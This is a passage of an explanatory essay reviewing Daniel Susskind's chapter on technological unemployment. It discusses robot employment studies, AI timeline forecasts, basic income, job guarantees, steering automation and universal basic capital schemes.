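In a 2025 essay, Susskind accepts the objection and gives essentially this reply. He also describes two other limits on automation. One is preference limits, which apply where customers want a person to do the work because they admire human art or achievement, or want someone who can feel what they are feeling. Chess has become more popular since machines overtook the best players, because people like watching other people compete.

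Moral limits apply where people think a human ought to make the decision, as when a judge sentences an offender. Some believe that only a person can be responsible for such a decision, however good a machine's decisions are.

Susskind doubts that either the preference for human workers or the moral limits on using machines will hold everywhere. Patients who prefer a human doctor today might change their minds if machines became much better at diagnosis. The moral limits will hold only for people who would insist on a human decision however much worse its results were. Even a lasting preference for humans may not create many jobs, since millions of people can watch the same few chess players. Care is more likely to provide many jobs, because a carer can look after only a few people at a time.

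### Evidence from American robots

The chapter's main evidence that machines can already reduce demand for human work more than they raise it comes from industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that between 1990 and 2007, each extra robot per thousand American workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and reduced pay by 0.42 per cent. Susskind reports both figures correctly. An earlier version (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for the share in work and 0.25 to 0.5 per cent for pay.

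They compared 722 local labour markets, whose exposure to robots depended on their industries. They measured each industry's technical progress by its use of robots in Europe, to separate it from the effects of local troubles. Places with one more robot per thousand workers saw employment fall by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent relative to places with none. They found no local employment gains in other occupations to offset the losses.

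The national figures are smaller because robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this benefit with a model of trade between places. They advise more caution about the national estimates than the local ones. When they extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect was 40 per cent smaller but the wage effect was 40 per cent larger, perhaps because some people had gone back to work for lower pay.

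The study is good evidence that a technology can reduce employment and wages across a whole region for well over a decade, and weaker evidence that it can do so across a country. But it directly supports only the second of Susskind's premises. It does not show that the complementing force weakens as machines take on more tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no negative effects from other capital or information technology in the same years, and Chinese imports reduced local employment by about two and a half times as much as robots did.

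### How much machines would have to do

The chapter cites a 2018 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which computer scientists gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Many forecasts now give much shorter timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), in the Free Press Journal, reports that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years.

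In his April lecture, Susskind advised some scepticism about such predictions from AI companies, because the companies benefit financially from them, but he took them seriously because of the money, talent and recent progress behind them. The forecasts are also about what machines will be able to do, and employers may take years to adopt a capable machine, or find that a person is still cheaper. If the forecasts of short timelines are right, though, structural unemployment could arrive well before the later part of the century.

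Demand for human work could fall even if machines cannot do everything. Susskind expects that some tasks may prove impossible or unprofitable to automate, and that law, custom or customers' preferences may reserve others for people. The outcome depends on how much demand there is for those tasks compared with the number of people who need work. In the last column of the table, people still do 9 per cent of the tasks that they and advanced machines compete for, and everyone who will accept the going wage has a job. But that wage is 10 per cent lower than at the start, even though the economy is five times as large, and some people may no longer find it worth accepting.

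## What the chapter asks of policymakers

Susskind ends the chapter with questions for governments rather than a programme. He asks how a society could share out income if wages did this less well, and what it could offer people who lose a sense of purpose along with their work. He also reports a proposal to prevent technological unemployment by steering the development of technology.

### Sharing income without enough wages

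A job is most people's main source of income, so the labour market is the main way a modern society divides up what it produces. Susskind thinks this arrangement is already under strain, as seen in the inequality between people who get far more for their work and those who get less. Technological unemployment would be an extreme form of the same inequality, in which some people's work earns them nothing. He therefore considers it a distraction to argue about whether most people will lose their jobs. The problem would be serious, he says, even if only 15 to 20 per cent of people lacked well-paid work.

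Susskind does not explain why he chose those figures. They also include people whose jobs pay too little, so a country could reach 15 per cent while its official unemployment rate stayed low.

Keynes expected people to be rich enough within a century to leave the "struggle for subsistence" behind. Susskind thinks he was right about growth but wrong to assume that everyone would automatically share in it. In his April 2026 lecture, Susskind put world output at about $11,000 to $12,000 per person, up from a few hundred of today's dollars two thousand years ago. But that is a world average, and governments tax and pay benefits within their own borders, so a poor country whose workers lost out to machines owned abroad might have little to tax.

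Susskind mentions the cost of new schemes only as something that preoccupies other people, which is a large omission. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), an expanded version of their own handbook chapter, Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue. Most governments also rely heavily on taxes on pay, which would bring in less as wages fell. Korinek and Juelfs would shift taxes towards land, activities that harm other people, and whatever gains from technology at workers' expense.

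They expect the bill to be easier to pay if machines replace all human labour, because output could then be many times larger. Growth would help less in the case Susskind has in mind, where a fifth of people lack decent work and the economy may be only somewhat richer than today.

### A job or an income

A government could offer paid work to anyone who wants it, which is a job guarantee, or pay people regularly whether or not they have a job, which is a basic income. Susskind suggests that a job guarantee would suit people who find purpose in work, and that a basic income would suit people who would rather find it elsewhere. He notes that almost 70 per cent of American workers are "not engaged" in their work or "actively disengaged" from it, and that only 50 per cent get a sense of identity from their job.

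These figures describe how people with jobs feel about them. Someone who is bored at work might still be miserable without it. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) gives evidence on both sides. When a survey asked people in seventeen rich countries what made their lives meaningful, only 25 per cent mentioned their work, but work was among the three most common answers in twelve of the countries. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, where a flax mill closed around the start of the Great Depression, three-quarters of families had nobody in work by 1932. Researchers there found that people borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, and that men without work walked more slowly. Later studies found that unemployment substantially reduces life satisfaction, even after accounting for the lost income.

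Susskind warns that all this evidence comes from societies organised around work and might not apply to one where most adults had no job. Korinek and Juelfs point out that unemployment makes working-age adults unhappy, but people tend to become happier when they retire. Part of the harm may therefore come from lacking a job when everyone expects you to have one. If only 15 or 20 per cent of people lacked work, that expectation would probably survive, and unemployment would hurt much as it does now.

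In the 2023 paper, Susskind treats the economic differences between a job guarantee and a basic income as technical, but they look more substantial in a made-up example. Suppose 15 out of 100 adults can't find work, and the government pays £15,000 a year to each person its scheme covers. A job guarantee costs £225,000 in wages, plus the cost of organising the work, minus the value of what people produce. A basic income for all 100 costs £1.5 million, though the government could recover much of it by taxing the 85 who still earn.

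Under the job guarantee, officials would have to find useful work for people even though machines could do most things more cheaply. Workers who knew their jobs existed only to keep them busy might find little purpose in the work.

### Whether to attach conditions

A universal basic income comes without conditions, while a conditional basic income requires recipients to do something in return. Susskind worries about how to maintain social solidarity if some people make no economic contribution, and says in a footnote that some might prefer conditions for this reason.

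Korinek and Juelfs criticise proposals that would require recipients to contribute to the social good, for example through public works, and cite Susskind's 2020 book among them. They imagine a planner who shares out both work and income to maximise total welfare. As machines produce more, the planner lets the least productive and least satisfied workers stop first, because society loses little output when they stop and they gain the most from leisure. Many welfare systems do the reverse and push people with low earning power into jobs.

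In their model, a government should encourage someone to work only if her work benefits other people, or benefits her in ways she overlooks. In simplified notation, the best subsidy for an hour of work is:

s = (E + M)/u′(c)

E is the benefit to other people, M is the benefit to the worker that she overlooks, and u′(c) is the value to her of an extra pound. If E is 2, M is 1 and an extra pound is worth 1 unit of welfare to her, the subsidy is £3 an hour. If the combined effect measured by E and M is harmful, the subsidy becomes a tax.

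Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on these values. They object to letting some people impose their view of a worthwhile contribution on others, and suspect there are better ways to provide the benefits of work than requiring it. But their model does not rule out Susskind's conditions. If taxpayers would vote to abolish a basic income for people who seemed to do nothing, then visible contributions benefit everyone who depends on the payment, and that benefit belongs in E. Susskind would need to show that the benefit is large and that nothing less intrusive would secure the same support.

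Susskind's 2023 paper contains a possible answer to the objection about freedom, though it isn't framed as a reply. Liberal philosophers often hold that the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Susskind argues that a government can't be neutral when there is too little work, because creating jobs favours work and not creating them favours family, community or leisure. On this view, an unconditional income isn't neutral either.

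This answer is only partly convincing. A person with an unconditional income could study, volunteer or care for a relative, and would lack only the option of a paid job. A government could restore that option by offering a job guarantee alongside the income. Susskind doubts that the government could create jobs varied enough to replace the choice people once had in the labour market.

### Steering technology towards workers

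Some economists want governments to use taxes and regulation to steer technology toward complementing workers instead of replacing them. Susskind compares their proposal to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's call for AI that is "provably beneficial" to people. He sets aside whether such steering is desirable or feasible, and treats the discussion as evidence that technological unemployment has become a practical concern. The evidence is weak, because someone could support steering to reduce inequality or waste without expecting a shortage of work.

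Acemoğlu makes such a case in the next chapter of the handbook, arguing that firms may automate too much when something holds wages above the value of what workers would otherwise do with their time. Suppose a minimum wage sets a worker's pay at £15 an hour, and a machine can do her job for £14. If she loses the job she will not find another, and she values her free time at £5 an hour. The firm saves £1 an hour by replacing her, but society spends £14 on a machine to free up time worth £5. If the machine cost £3, replacing her would make society better off.

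In this example, a tax of £10 on each hour of machine work would lead the firm to the right choice in both cases. The £14 machine would cost it £24, so it would keep the worker, while the £3 machine would cost £13 and still replace her. But £10 is the gap between her pay and the value of her time, and that gap differs between workers and is hard for a regulator to observe.

Acemoğlu admits that regulators would struggle to distinguish barely worthwhile automation from highly productive automation, or AI that creates new tasks from AI that automates low-skilled work while helping managers. He thinks these are measurement problems that more research might solve. A simpler first step would be to change the American tax code, which taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software. Making the rates more equal would remove one incentive to automate without requiring anyone to judge particular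 machines.

Susskind also wants to redirect AI research. Large technology companies fund most of it, and many of them make money by replacing people with algorithms. He would rather see tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, or let nurses make more decisions about care. He stresses that his arguments are theoretical and that there is not yet enough evidence to know how much these distortions matter.

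Korinek and Juelfs also support steering, but only while wages remain an important source of income. Mild steering does society little harm, because the first machines a small tax discourages were barely worth using. They think the case changes if labour becomes redundant, meaning that machines can replace people for less than it costs to keep a person alive. People would then need income from capital or benefits. In the United States, the typical family's wealth equals only about two years of its income.

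The two chapters differ partly over what work is for. In articles Susskind quotes in 2023, Acemoğlu says that good jobs give people purpose and that redistribution does not. Korinek and Juelfs would let people leave jobs they don't enjoy, and expect society to find other sources of purpose in the long run. Acemoğlu's approach also depends on the superiority assumption, which Susskind expects to weaken.

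### Contribution and power

In his April 2026 lecture, Susskind lists four problems: distribution, contribution, power and meaning. His chapter already covered distribution and meaning, and his worry there about solidarity touched on contribution. He now says that people need opportunities both to contribute and to be seen contributing, and that this has received far less attention than sharing income fairly.

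The chapter also asks policymakers to deal with a newer problem, the political power of technology companies. Susskind thinks competition law gives governments good tools for dealing with a company that overcharges customers or dominates a market, but they have no comparable framework for one whose political influence threatens liberty, democracy or social justice.

Acemoğlu describes another way power could shift. Owners of capital have sometimes made concessions because production stopped without workers' cooperation. A strike matters less if machines do the work, so people could lose bargaining power just when they most needed transfers. Korinek and Juelfs say that a much richer society should "in principle" find it easy to share, but if Acemoğlu is right, it might not choose to. But pensioners can't strike either, and in many democracies their votes secure them large public pensions.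 The danger is greater where automation weakens democracy, which Acemoğlu also considers possible.

Susskind remains optimistic because he thinks technology will solve the oldest economic problem, how to produce enough for everyone to live on. He would rather face the four problems he describes than the poverty that people lived with for most of history. That is a reason to prefer the future to the distant past, but it is less reassuring to someone who has a good job now and may lose it.

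### Proposals and experiments

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), an essay collection Susskind co-edited, contains more concrete proposals and covers some topics the chapter omits. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025) lists an essay by Korinek and Lee Lockwood on financing and one by Anna Yelizarova proposing a "global dividend" to share gains across borders.

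Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, propose giving everyone an investment account, so that people earn income from machines as part-owners. The richest 10 per cent of Americans owned 93 per cent of shares by 2024, and a cash benefit would not change that. They also think shared ownership would avoid dividing society into givers and takers.

One of their funding ideas is a 1 per cent tax on what large companies earn in California from online platforms, targeted advertising and sales of personal data. It would have raised $434 million a year on 2021 figures, or about $11 for each Californian. They expect it would raise much more now. But at a 4 per cent return, a person would need $300,000 of capital to receive $12,000 a year.

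Several governments have adopted small schemes that resemble parts of this proposal. The table shows their status in late 2025, when Berggruen and Gardels wrote.

| Scheme | What the government provides | Status in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Child Trust Fund, United Kingdom | Deposits in children's savings accounts | Launched in 2003, ended in 2011 |
| CalKIDS, California | Up to $1,500 towards further education for low-income pupils | Running |
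| Trump Accounts, United States | $1,000 for each eligible child, locked until 18 | Law passed in July 2025, with accounts to start from July 2026 |
| Early start pension, Germany | €10 a month for children aged 6 to 17 | Planned for 2026 |
| Permanent Fund Dividend, Alaska | Regular cash payments from oil revenue | Running |

None of these schemes tests whether capital can replace wages. The British accounts were worth £9 billion in April 2023, or about £1,400 for each of the 6.3 million opened, and £2 billion of the total came from the government. A $1,000 deposit growing at 5 per cent a year would reach about $2,400 after eighteen years. A child born in 2026 could not withdraw it until 2044, long after some forecasters expect machines to match people at most work. Alaska's dividend is the closest to a basic income, but it supplements the wages of people who still rely on jobs.

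The British scheme also shows how easily a later government can end such a policy. It closed during the spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis.

Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) proposes a system that could adapt to either of Susskind's kinds of unemployment. AI Adjustment Insurance would give longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference if a worker's next job pays less. A Digital Dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector, would pay everyone a small amount. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government could raise the dividend towards a full income.

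The insurance requires someone to decide who lost a job because of AI, which economists have struggled to do even with millions of payroll records. It could also miss young people whom firms never hired, the group for whom the American evidence of harm is strongest. The dividend avoids both problems because everyone receives it.

Someone would still have to decide when to raise the dividend. Susskind gives no trigger beyond his rough 15 to 20 per cent, and does not say which institution should act. Unemployment alone would be a poor signal, since it also rises in ordinary recessions. If a government waited until it was sure that vacancies and pay had fallen for good, many people might already have spent their savings. Starting with a small dividend would at least put the tax and the payment system in place before anyone had to make that judgement.
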